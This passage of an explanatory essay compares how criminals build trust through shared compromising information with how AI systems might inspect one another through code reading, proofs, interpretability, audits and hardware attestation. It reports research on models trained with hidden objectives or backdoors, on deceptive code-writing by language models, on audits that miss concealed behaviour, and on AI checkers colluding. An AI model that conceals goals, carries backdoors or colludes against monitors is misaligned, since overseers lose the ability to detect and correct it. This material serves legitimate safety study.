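The arrangement is also hard to end, because nobody can prove that he has destroyed every copy of a document, whereas a human hostage can simply go home when the deal is done. This helps partners who need each other's silence for years, but it also lets a greedy partner demand money long afterwards. If one partner is arrested, the police may offer him leniency in exchange for the same evidence that had kept both partners quiet.

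### Who should hold the evidence?

A group with more than two members has to decide who holds evidence against whom. A member is easier to control when a colleague holds evidence against them, but if the police catch the colleague, they may find the evidence too. Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006), in *How to Organize Crime*, worked out which arrangement serves the group best.

In their example, the group gains 1 for each of its four members who gives someone else evidence against himself, and loses 2 for each member the police catch. When the police catch a member, they also catch everyone he holds evidence against. Ann and Bob hold evidence against each other, and the police have a 25% chance of catching each of them. Carl and Dora are easier to catch. Carl can exchange evidence with Dora or give his to Ann.

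| Chance that the police catch Carl, and the same for Dora | Expected loss if Carl gives his evidence to Dora | Expected loss if Carl gives his evidence to Ann |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.35 |

If Carl gives the evidence to Ann, he can be caught through Bob as well as through her, because an arrest of Bob leads the police to Ann and then to Carl. At 30%, this makes Dora the safer choice, and the group does best as two separate pairs. At 60%, Dora is so likely to be caught that Carl should choose Ann despite the risk from Bob. The better choice switches from Dora to Ann at about 44%. Groups whose members run similar risks should therefore form pairs, while groups with unequal risks should leave the evidence with the members the police are least likely to catch.

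If the police watch every member equally, the group may form pairs, which limit the damage from any one arrest. Baccara and Bar-Isaac show that in such cases the police do better to ignore one member completely and watch the others equally. The group then forms a hierarchy in which that member holds the compromising information about the others, an arrangement that works less well than the pairs would have. This result assumes that the members know whom the police are watching.

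## Does shared compromising information hold real criminal groups together?

In *Cooperation in criminal organizations*, Campana and Varese (2013) looked for the same bond among gangsters, who risked long prison sentences rather than the €4 penalty the students in Bologna faced. The evidence came from Italian police files on two groups. One was a clan of the Camorra, the mafia of Naples and its region, based about 50 kilometres north of the city. The other was a Russian mafia group that had moved from Moscow to Rome in the 1990s.

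### The wiretaps

The police had secretly tapped the phones of each group's key members. In the transcripts, the researchers found 1,370 contacts among the core members of the Camorra clan and 295 among those of the Russian group. Campana, writing in the RCMP magazine, puts the membership at 51 and 22, respectively. Groups of those sizes contain 1,275 and 231 possible pairs, so there was an average of only about one recorded contact per pair.

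Campana and Varese turned the transcripts into matrices, tables with a row and a column for every member. They recorded how often each pair was in contact, whether the two had shared information about violent acts, and whether they had family ties. They looked for blood ties to the boss in the Camorra clan and to any other member in the Russian group.

Ordinary regression treats every pair as separate evidence, but one talkative member of the Camorra clan affects 50 pairs. The researchers therefore used the Multivariate Quadratic Assignment Procedure, a kind of regression that repeatedly shuffles the members' names and checks how often the shuffled data show a relationship as strong as the real one.

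In both groups, members who had shared information about violence were in touch more often. This predicted contact more strongly than kinship did, even in the Camorra clan, where family ties also mattered. The researchers also sorted the conversations into four kinds of work: managing the group, acquiring resources, providing protection and investing money. Shared information about violence predicted cooperation even on tasks that required no violence, such as obtaining clean bank accounts, so the pattern did not arise only because members had to talk to each other about violent acts.

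The Camorra boss also made his men commit murders jointly, according to a passage of the study quoted in Washington Monthly. They had to shoot at the same time, and each had to fire at least once. Nobody could claim that he had only watched, and each man could testify against all the others. The men presumably also faced similar sentences, so each had about as much to lose as the rest. Campana and Varese interpret the rule as a way of making each man a hostage to the others, though the boss may also have wanted to test his men's nerve or make sure the victim died.

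### Did the secrets come before the trust?

The correlation between violence and contact could appear even if shared secrets had no effect on trust, because frequent contact could itself produce the shared secrets. Suppose every phone call has a 5% chance of mentioning a violent act, whoever is speaking. Two men who speak twice have about a 10% chance of discussing violence at least once, while two who speak 40 times have an 87% chance.

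People also confide in partners they already trust. Shuffling the names shows that the link between sharing secrets and working together is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it can't show which came first. A better test would record when each pair first shared a secret and whether they worked together more afterwards. Calderoni and colleagues did something similar for the 'Ndrangheta when they used past meetings to predict later ones.

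Phone records may also understate the importance of kinship. Brothers who regularly eat together have less need to phone each other, and they may discuss their most sensitive business in person.

Above all, contact is a poor measure of loyalty. The FBI agent Joseph Pistone must have talked to members of the Bonanno family constantly while he collected evidence against them. To measure loyalty, we would want to know who testified after an arrest and whether those who had killed together were less likely to testify.

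### Bribes and shared records

Shared wrongdoing may also bind people who bribe one another, such as the Chinese businessmen mentioned by Gambetta and Przepiorka who visit prostitutes together. But an evening out also lets them talk, drink and spend money on each other, so they might grow closer even if none of them could report the others.

The Brazilian construction company Odebrecht kept much more damaging evidence. According to the slides *How Is Illegal Activity Organized?*, it paid $788 million in bribes across 12 countries through a special department with an encrypted computer system and codenames for politicians. The chief executive kept a spreadsheet of what the company owed to whom. The slides describe these records as a mutual hostage because they incriminated both sides. But a company that pays bribes on this scale needs accounts anyway, so the records don't prove that anyone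 kept them as a threat.

The slides draw on 6,486 cases of illegal dealing. A language model classified how the parties came to trust each other, with compromising information as one of the categories. As of October 2025, a planned comparison with human coders on 80 cases was still to be done. The category is also hard to apply, because almost every bribe gives each party something to reveal, whether or not that affects what they do.

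In a smaller set of 772 cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials, the payer took the first risk 90% of the time and the official 2%. Paying first could help create a bond, since an official who has taken the money is already compromised. But officials may also insist on early payment simply because they have the stronger bargaining position.

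Court files are better evidence of how such bonds fail than of how often they hold, because partners who keep each other's secrets seldom appear in them. At Odebrecht, 77 executives made plea bargains, and the records that had supported the scheme became evidence for the prosecution. According to the slides, the collapse was due to unequal exposure, since the company could blame rogue employees while individual employees faced decades in prison. In 2015 one employee, Fernando Migliaccio, discovered he was going to be the scapegoat.

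The case was part of Lava Jato, or Car Wash, a Brazilian corruption investigation. *The Criminalization of Corruption in Latin America* (2021) counts 278 leniency and plea agreements with people and companies between 2014 and 2020, along with at least 546 arrests and 219 convictions. Some of the convictions may not last. The Global Anticorruption Blog describes a campaign by Supreme Court justice Dias Toffoli to reverse them.

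### What an arrested partner gains by talking

Suppose two men commit a robbery that carries ten years in prison. Each also has evidence that the other committed an older robbery, which carries eight. The police arrest both men. Unless one of them talks, prosecutors can prove only a minor offence that carries two years. They will drop that charge if either man helps them. The table shows one man's sentence if both stay silent, and his sentence if he talks and his partner takes revenge by revealing the old robbery.

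| Prosecutors' offer | Both stay silent | He talks and his partner takes revenge |
|---|---|---|
| No leniency | 2 years | 18 years |
| Immunity for the joint robbery only | 2 years | 8 years |
| Immunity for every crime he admits | 2 years | 0 years |

The old robbery keeps him quiet in the first two rows but has no effect in the third, because he can confess to it before his partner reveals it. Campana similarly suggests in the RCMP magazine that plea bargaining can weaken criminal groups by reducing the value of the compromising information their members hold.

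He also has to worry that his partner will accept the broad offer first, which would leave him with 18 years. Even if the deal still required him to serve three years, he would do better to take it if he thought there was more than about a 6% chance that his partner would otherwise talk. Prosecutors will want his evidence more if his partner's crimes are worse.

Criminal groups can counter offers of leniency with violence against members who cooperate and against their relatives. Tommaso Buscetta, a Sicilian mafioso who became a state witness in the 1980s, lost eight relatives in a mafia war before he cooperated, and the mafia killed more afterwards. Witness protection is partly an attempt to put witnesses' relatives out of the group's reach.

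The threat of prison also weakens once a man has little freedom left to lose. Giuseppe Setola led a Camorra squad that murdered 18 people in 2008. By 2014 he was serving several life sentences, so his accomplices could hardly deter him by threatening him with another. ANSA's *Camorra death squad leader Setola asks to turn State witness* (2014) reports that he told a court he had decided to cooperate and asked the state to save his family from a rival clan. Prosecutors still had to decide whether to accept his offer.

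### Italy's state witnesses

Prosecutors had great difficulty convicting mafiosi without help from insiders. *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2013) reports that courts convicted only ten of 178 defendants in two Sicilian trials in the late 1960s, but 360 of 474 in the Maxi Trial, which ended in 1987 and relied heavily on Buscetta and another insider. The Maxi Trial prosecutors also had a new law that made mafia membership itself a crime, and witness intimidation and evidence tampering had damaged at least one of the earlier trials.

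In 1991 Italy introduced lighter sentences for mafiosi who cooperated, along with a protection programme. By 2008 the programme covered 833 former accomplices. They rarely talked before they were under investigation, as the payoff example would predict, since a man whom nobody suspects has no sentence to reduce.

Mafia murders rose to 719 in 1991, then fell to 119 in 2007. Other murders in regions with little organised crime did not follow this pattern. Prosecutions for mafia association also rose relative to the number of such crimes the police reported, while the same ratio for ordinary criminal association changed much less.

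Acconcia and colleagues see this as evidence that the programme worked, but acknowledge other explanations. The government may have put more resources into fighting the mafia at the same time, or more aggressive prosecutors may have pushed for the law and won more cases. The 1991 reforms also increased penalties for mafia members who did not cooperate. The researchers had no local prosecution figures from before 1993, so they could not test whether the trend changed when the law did.

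Some of the most powerful bosses, including Totò Riina and Bernardo Provenzano, refused to cooperate even when they faced several life sentences, saying they were protecting their status as men of honour. But Antonio Iovine, one of four former bosses of the Camorra's Casalesi clan, became a state witness in 2014, according to ANSA's *Top Camorra mobster turns State witness* (2014).

Only 95 of the witnesses in the programme in 2008 came from the 'Ndrangheta, while the Sicilian Mafia and the Camorra each accounted for roughly a third of the total. The 'Ndrangheta recruits through blood ties, so a member who testifies may have to send his own brother to prison. This suggests kinship may prevent testimony better than it predicts phone calls. But a fair comparison would also require knowing how many members of each mafia prosecutors had a chance to persuade.

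### Leniency in a laboratory cartel

Firms in a cartel, which secretly agree on prices, can also inform on one another. *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2015) tested how leniency affects such agreements by having 256 students in Rome play as competing firms in pairs. Each firm earned 100 points a round if both charged the competitive price, and 180 if both charged the price that maximized their joint earnings. A player who undercut a partner charging that higher price could earn 296 and leave the partner with 20.

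Players who discussed prices became liable to a fine. With fines alone, a player who reported the cartel also paid. With leniency, a player who alone reported it paid nothing, while the partner paid in full. A player could undercut the partner and report the cartel before the partner saw the new price.

In one comparison, the fine was 1,000 points and the authorities never found a cartel on their own, so players paid only if one of them reported it. Leniency lowered the rate of attempts to form a cartel by 25.8 percentage points compared with fines alone. Across all the versions with leniency, players who undercut their partners also secretly reported them in 68 of 104 cases, compared with 1 of 524 under fines alone.

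Bigoni and colleagues explain the result through the least trust that makes it worthwhile to keep an agreement:

minimum trust = L / (L + G).

If a player's partner cheats, the player loses L by keeping the agreement instead of cheating too. If the partner keeps the agreement, the player gains G by keeping it instead of cheating. If L is 10 and G is 40, he should keep the agreement if he thinks his partner is at least 20% likely to keep it. If cheats also report their partners, and this raises L to 60, he needs to be at least 60% sure.

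The students seem to have feared each other more than the authorities. Raising the chance of independent detection from zero to 2% reduced attempts to form cartels by 16 points with fines alone, but by only 2.9 points with leniency, a drop that could have been chance.

Fines without leniency also gave players a way to punish one another. Cheated players sometimes reported the cartel, even though they had to pay the fine too. They did this more often when the fine was smaller, in 12 of 61 cases at 200 points compared with 9 of 101 at 1,000. Gambetta and Przepiorka describe the same use of the authorities.

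In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (2008), the same researchers found that leniency discouraged new cartels but stabilised the surviving ones, perhaps because only the most trusting pairs still took the risk. When they paid players for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level.

The largest fine in the experiment was worth €5, and participants had no reason to fear revenge from their partners outside the laboratory. Evidence from real corruption is less precise. A doctoral thesis, *Non-trial resolutions for corruption crimes and the Brazilian case* (2026), found signs that Brazil's 2013 reforms, which introduced similar settlements, deterred corruption. It also questioned whether political and institutional conditions would let such policies last.

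### Discovery and blackmail

Once the police had recorded the Camorra members discussing violence, a partner's silence could no longer protect them. But the members did not know about the recordings, so the secrets may have kept influencing them until the arrests, because a criminal decides whether to cheat based on what he believes the police know.

A mutual bond can also become one-sided. Suppose two smugglers would each lose 100 if the other exposed him, so neither dares to demand money. If one of them becomes too old and ill to go to prison, he would lose only 10. He can then demand 50, and his partner may pay to avoid losing 100. The partner may face the same demand next year, since copies of the evidence may remain.

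A blackmailed criminal who expects the demands to continue may prefer to confess. Leniency for confessing makes this easier, so it can protect a criminal from blackmail as well as help the police. Before confessing, he must consider whether the blackmailer has already made a deal with the police.

People who hide money through others can face a similar imbalance. Anders Jahre, a Norwegian shipping magnate, made Thorleif Monsen, a man in the Cayman Islands, the formal owner of shares that really belonged to Jahre. According to *How Is Illegal Activity Organized?*, Monsen moved the assets to his own bank after Jahre's death and created foundations for himself and his family. The secrecy that had hidden the fortune from tax authorities also made it hard for Jahre's heirs to recover it.

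### The cost of letting partners know

The police can catch any partner who holds compromising information. The model Baccara and Bar-Isaac used to work out who should hold this information can also show when sharing it harms a group more than the extra cooperation helps.

Suppose that the police have a 25% chance of catching each of two members independently. If they exchange evidence, each man's risk rises to about 44%, because the police can now reach him through the other. Sharing is worthwhile when

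benefit of sharing > loss from capture × 0.1875,

where 0.1875 is the increase in each man's risk. If the benefit per member is 1 and each capture costs the group 2, they should share. If each capture costs 6, the expected loss is 1.125, and they should keep their secrets to themselves.

By this reasoning, the Camorra boss's firing party was a risky way to create trust. If five men shoot together, each has a 25% chance of arrest, and anyone arrested exposes the rest, the police have a 76% chance of learning about all five. In the simplest version of the model, once a member has given one colleague evidence against himself, giving it to three more doesn't make him more cooperative. The boss may have needed several gunmen anyway, or he may have believed that a man would hesitate more before betraying four killers than one.

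The model assumes that the police always learn what a captured member knows, but in practice this depends partly on whether he talks. If only one captured member in five gave up his partner, exchanging evidence in the two-man example would raise each man's risk from 25% to about 29%, not 44%. A leniency programme that persuades everyone to talk therefore makes sharing more dangerous, and it also weakens the threats that the shared evidence was supposed to support.

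Baccara and Bar-Isaac also consider police who watch for crimes rather than watch particular people. Members who take less part in the crimes are then less likely to be caught, so the group sometimes does best by giving the evidence to one person who takes no part and escapes detection. Baccara and Bar-Isaac compare this to accounts of the Sicilian Mafia, in which the leaders hold a great deal of information and enforce discipline but usually leave the crimes to others.

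## How could one AI system inspect another?

Criminals rely on tattoos, court files and shared secrets because they cannot directly observe what a partner is thinking. An AI system is a collection of computer files, so another system could in principle examine it before agreeing to anything. Direct inspection means examining a system's code, weights or internal activity rather than judging it by its outputs and behavior. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the system responds.

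Game theorists began to study this kind of inspection in the 1980s, using programs short enough for a person to read in full.

### Programs that read each other's code

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do, and they play only once. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs:

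| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 each | You get −1, the other gets 3 |
| You defect | You get 3, the other gets −1 | 0 each |

You gain 3 if the other player cooperates, and you lose 1 if you cooperate. You therefore get 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. If both players reason this way, each gets 0, when each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

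Suppose instead that each player writes a program that reads the other's code before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both earn 2. If one player submits a program that defects, the programs differ, so the other program defects too, and the player who submitted the defecting program gets 0 instead of 3. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, so the pair is a program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz defined in 2004. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the program itself to papers from 1984 and 1988.

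In the ordinary game, a player can switch to defecting without affecting the other player's choice. Here the switch shows up in the code, and the other program responds to it.

However, the test for identical code is brittle. One extra blank line would make the two programs defect, even though they would otherwise behave the same way. Programs that two companies wrote separately would almost certainly fail the test, so the players have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

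### Proving that the other will cooperate

A program can instead look for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) developed this approach. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length, such as DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

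When two copies of DupocBot meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Both find such a proof, and so cooperate, if they can search for long enough proofs. This result is surprising because each proof seems to require the other first.

The reason is a result in logic from 1955, Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. Anyone can confirm this by reading the code, and so can the formal system. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and both programs find the proof. (The full argument also has to show that the proof is short enough to find.)

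No program can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate, and a sound proof system proves only true statements. It defects against a program that always defects, since it finds no proof that the program will cooperate.

CupodBot is more trusting and fares worse. It cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when it meets DupocBot, neither program finds the proof it is looking for, so DupocBot defects by default and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates by default and gets −1. Two copies of CupodBot even defect against each other, because Löb's theorem lets each prove that the other will defect.

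Proofs can also be too long to find. For example, suppose a program cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, and decides by searching for a proof that it is facing CupodBot. It would cooperate with DupocBot, but to establish this, DupocBot must prove that the program's search will fail. Whether a short enough proof exists is an open problem, so DupocBot might defect against a program that would have cooperated.

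Another approach is to run the other program and see what it does. If two programs both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a solution in which each program has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates the other and copies its choice. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 programs on average. This method also works on programs that are hard to interpret, such as AI systems whose weights nobody can read.

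### How accurate must the inspection be?

The payoffs in the table allow a rough answer. Suppose every player inspects the other and cooperates only with programs that pass. A genuine program passes with probability g, and a program that always defects passes with probability f. When two genuine programs meet, each gains 3 if it passes and pays 1 if the other passes, so it earns 2g on average. A cheat that meets a genuine program earns 3f. Cheating does not pay if

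3f < 2g.

If genuine programs pass 90% of the time, inspection can let through almost 60% of cheats and still deter cheating. But if cooperating reduces a program's payoff by 2.7 instead of 1, genuine programs earn only 0.3g, and inspection must stop more than 90% of cheats.

Duclaux and colleagues studied a set of eight programs that had incomplete information about each other. Each program received a signal that narrowed down which of the eight it was facing. They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty that the signal removed, from 0 to 1. They also varied caution, meaning how sure a program had to be, before cooperating, that it was facing one it would cooperate with. Then they simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread.

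Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When programs required 80% confidence and the signal reflected how the other program behaved, every population ended in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. A transparency of 0.14 was enough for cooperation when programs required only 50% confidence, but full transparency was necessary when they required certainty.

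These numbers depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about two pairings whose outcomes nobody has proved. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result. If both players can always replace their programs with ones that act differently but send the same signals, reading the signals achieves nothing, and the prisoner's dilemma ends in defection as usual. They give the example of testing, where a player sees only how the other's program behaves on certain test cases, and the program can behave differently everywhere else. Tests therefore deter cheating only if the program cannot tell them from the actual game.

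### Language models as players

Until recently, this research mostly concerned programs people wrote by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read such programs and write their own.

The reading test used 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict from the code whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names. It still scored 84% when they replaced all the names in the code with random strings, so it was not relying only on descriptive names. Newer models would presumably do better.

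An accuracy of 88% would easily satisfy the condition above if a model were equally accurate about genuine programs and cheats. Genuine programs would earn 1.76 and cheats 0.36. But nobody had written these 239 programs to fool a reader.

In the writing test, copies of the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, then revised them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. The researchers told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive copies wrote code that seemed mainly meant to mislead, but they did not do much better than their opponents. After the first round, the programs relied less on reading the opponent's code, as the models adapted to how the opponent had played.

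When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated which kinds of player would spread, honest and deceptive players were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, players that simply maximised their payoff took over. Readable code therefore didn't guarantee honest players, even under the assumption that every player saw its opponent's real code.

### Why weights are harder to read than code

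A programmer can make an ordinary program cooperate by writing a line of code that tells it to, but a language model contains no such line. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model performs well. Researchers know exactly what arithmetic the model performs, but not why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see.

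Proof-based cooperation is therefore not yet possible, because nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will keep an agreement. The brittle test works much better, because two systems can check whether their weights are identical by comparing the files, without understanding the weights. This could help copies of the same model recognise one another. But identical weights do not guarantee identical choices, because copies may have different instructions and may work for owners with opposing interests.

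To inspect a system that is not its copy, an AI system would have to understand the other system's weights. Studying individual neurons, the small units inside a network that each combine many inputs into one number, is of limited help because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

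The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with fewer neurons than concepts to represent uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

### How readable are individual neurons?

In 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that explanations of a model's computation based on neurons were as compact as those based on sparse autoencoders.

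In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further, arguing in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. They had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of an early image network. In later networks of the same size, trained on the same data but with ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

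*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) supports part of this view. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it adds the word "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

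They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent related concepts, so a patient inspector could still trace the knowledge.

How much the inspecting system would have to read is a separate problem. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argues that only a small share of a model's neurons matter at any moment. In the model tested, keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the relevant parts raised prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error to the same level. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times as high.

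These findings are compatible because single neurons could be easy to understand even if explanations of whole decisions get longer as models grow. The length may matter less to an AI inspector than to a person, because a machine can read millions of neurons. But the inspector still has to use them to predict what the other system will do in new situations. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on models whose designs are secret.

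### Audits for hidden objectives

Researchers test inspection methods by training a model to have a secret objective or habit and asking auditors to find it. In a 2025 exercise, three of four teams of people discovered that a model had a hidden objective. In another exercise, auditors could not tell from conversation alone which models were deliberately doing badly on tests. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes both exercises and reports a much larger trial.

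Researchers trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

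| Auditor's tools and targets | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation, all 56 models | 35.5% |
| Ordinary conversation and the best extra tool, all 56 models | 58.0% |
| Average over all sets of tools, easiest type of model | 51.3% |
| Average over all sets of tools, hardest type of model | 22.2% |

The best tool used another model to write many different passages for the target to continue, in the hope that a continuation would reveal something. It did not examine the weights. Tools that read the target's internal activity helped mainly with the easiest type of model. In one such case, a sparse autoencoder raised the auditor's success at finding a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. On models with the more effective training against confession, these tools made the auditor slightly worse on average, partly because misleading output can distract it from better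 leads.

Haiku is a small model, and a stronger auditor would probably have done better. But Haiku had the advantage of knowing that every model had something to hide. A real inspector deciding whether to trust a partner would not know this, and would also have to recognise when nothing is wrong.

*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) shows how hard that can be. The researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code when it inferred that it was working with other AI systems. An auditor saw 36 samples of a model's output and had to say whether the model had a hidden policy. It answered yes in 10 of 10 runs for the altered model, but also in 9 of 10 for a normal one. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an inspector with these error rates would reject every cheat but also 90% of genuine partners, so two genuine programs would earn 0.2 each on average instead of 2. The auditor's answers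 did distinguish the two models when it had to identify what triggered the behaviour.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. For example, a Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

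An AI had to predict whether such changes would alter a model's behaviour. The researchers gave it one of three tools that read the model's internal activity, all of which had helped in earlier audits. None improved its predictions. The tools often identified both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other. This is discouraging for inspection, because a partner needs to know what the other system would do if circumstances changed.

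The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects the results. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the training used to plant a behaviour can damage a model's general abilities. Among 19 models, one tool for reading internal activity worked better on those that still resembled the original. Other training methods left unusually clear traces inside the model. A tool can therefore perform worse or better in an audit than it would on an ordinary system.

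Neurons may also be useful here. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours by comparing an altered model with the original, though a prospective partner might not have an original to compare. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An inspector who only asked the model questions could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.

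### Attestation

Even a perfect audit would cover only the files the auditor examined. The owner could show one set of weights and run another, and undetectable swaps like this prevent cooperation in theory. Attestation is technical proof that the program examined is the one running.

One method uses trusted hardware, a chip designed to hold a secret key that even its owner cannot read. When a program starts, the chip calculates the program's fingerprint, a short number that would almost certainly be different if anyone had changed the program, and signs it with the key. The inspector checks the signature using the manufacturer's public information and compares the fingerprint with that of the audited files. The inspector also sends a new random number for the chip to include in what it signs, so the owner cannot reuse an old answer.

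This moves some of the trust to the chip's manufacturer, which could make a mistake or come under pressure from a government. Physical access is another weakness, because researchers have extracted secret keys from commercial chips of this kind, and anyone with such a key could sign a false fingerprint. The risk is greater when the inspected party owns the building where the chips are.

The fingerprint also has to cover everything that affects the system's behaviour. The same weights can produce different behaviour with different instructions, tools or stored memories, and a system that keeps learning soon differs from the one the auditor examined. Attestation can prove that a particular model is running, but it doesn't make the weights easier to understand or show what the model will do.

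An inspector with a copy of the weights can also check outputs by repeating a random sample of the system's computations and seeing whether the results match. Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions and the owner secretly uses a different model for 100 of them. An inspector who repeats 200 decisions at random has about an 87% chance of including at least one of the 100. If the owner switches models only for the single most valuable decision, the chance of including it is 2%.

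Small rounding differences between chips can make the same model give slightly different results, so an inspector has to tolerate some mismatches and could miss a small change to the model. A check after the event only helps if the inspector can still undo the damage or punish the owner. Cryptographic proofs can in principle show that an output came from a particular model without revealing its weights, but for large models they have generally required far more computing power than running the model.

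### Would transparency make agreement easy?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that a system can decide to cooperate if it can reliably tell from another system's code that the other will cooperate in return. Their experiment also suggests that two language models could avoid reading each other's weights by each writing a short program and letting the programs carry out the deal. Each side would then need to understand only a page of code. This would suit a decision such as when to release a payment. But the models would still need attestation that the programs actually controlled the decision, and a model could follow the payment program while cheating in a way the program did not cover.

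Duclaux and colleagues also expect greater transparency to make advanced language models cooperate more. They see this partly as a danger, because systems that are supposed to check one another could collude. They hope interpretability will reveal the features of a model that others need to see, but acknowledge a large gap between their short programs and real neural networks.

Transparency makes cooperation possible, but systems that can read each other perfectly may still fail to cooperate. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, since a program that always defects gives the other no reason to cooperate. In a 2020 experiment by Adrian Hutter, cited by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, learning systems that were transparent to one another did not end up cooperating.

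The owners may also refuse to allow inspection. A company that gives a rival its model's weights gives away the product, because the rival can then run the model. Trusted hardware might help by letting an auditing program examine both systems in private and release only its verdict. Each company would then have to trust the auditing program, which is easier than trusting the other company's model only if the program is short enough to read.

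## Which of the criminals' problems would inspection remove?

A criminal cannot see whether a partner is an impostor, will cheat, is competent, or will talk later. Between AI systems, inspection would help most with judging competence and least with what a partner does later. The table also includes the problem of someone else reading the messages, as happened to Anom's customers.

| Problem | Effect of inspection | What the effect depends on |
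|---|---|---|
| False identity | Removes it for the program, but not for the owner | Proof that the program examined is the one that will act |
| Incompetence | Mostly removes it | Permission to test a copy |
| Hidden disloyalty | Reduces it | How well the inspector can read dispositions from the weights |
| Later betrayal | Leaves it, though repeated checks help | Whether the system, its instructions or its circumstances change |
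| Hidden observers and decoys | Leaves it | Evidence about the hardware and the people around the system |

### False identity

Inspection removes the problem of false identity only if attestation covers the program that will act, including its instructions, and shows that each message came from that program.

Even then, the inspector would not know whom the program works for. A fraudster and a police force can rent the same model and give it the same instructions, so everything the inspector examines would be identical. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes giving every AI agent an identifier linked to its human or corporate owner. This would help honest businesses, but whoever runs the register could enter a false owner, just as a state can create a false criminal record for an undercover officer.

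### Testing skill on a copy

An AI system doesn't need a track record or someone to vouch for its skill, because a prospective partner can give a copy of it some work and check the results.

Such testing is also better evidence than a public record. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A tester can choose tasks as hard as the real job, and can repeat them far more often than any gang could test a safe-cracker. At 95% confidence, 20 successes in a row show only that the failure rate is below about 14%, while 300 in a row show that it is below about 1%.

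The copy must work without outside help, because otherwise a more capable system could secretly supply the answers. It also needs the same tools and computing power that the original will have. An owner could mislead the tester without changing the weights by giving the copy much more computing power for the test than the original will have on the job.

### Hidden loyalty

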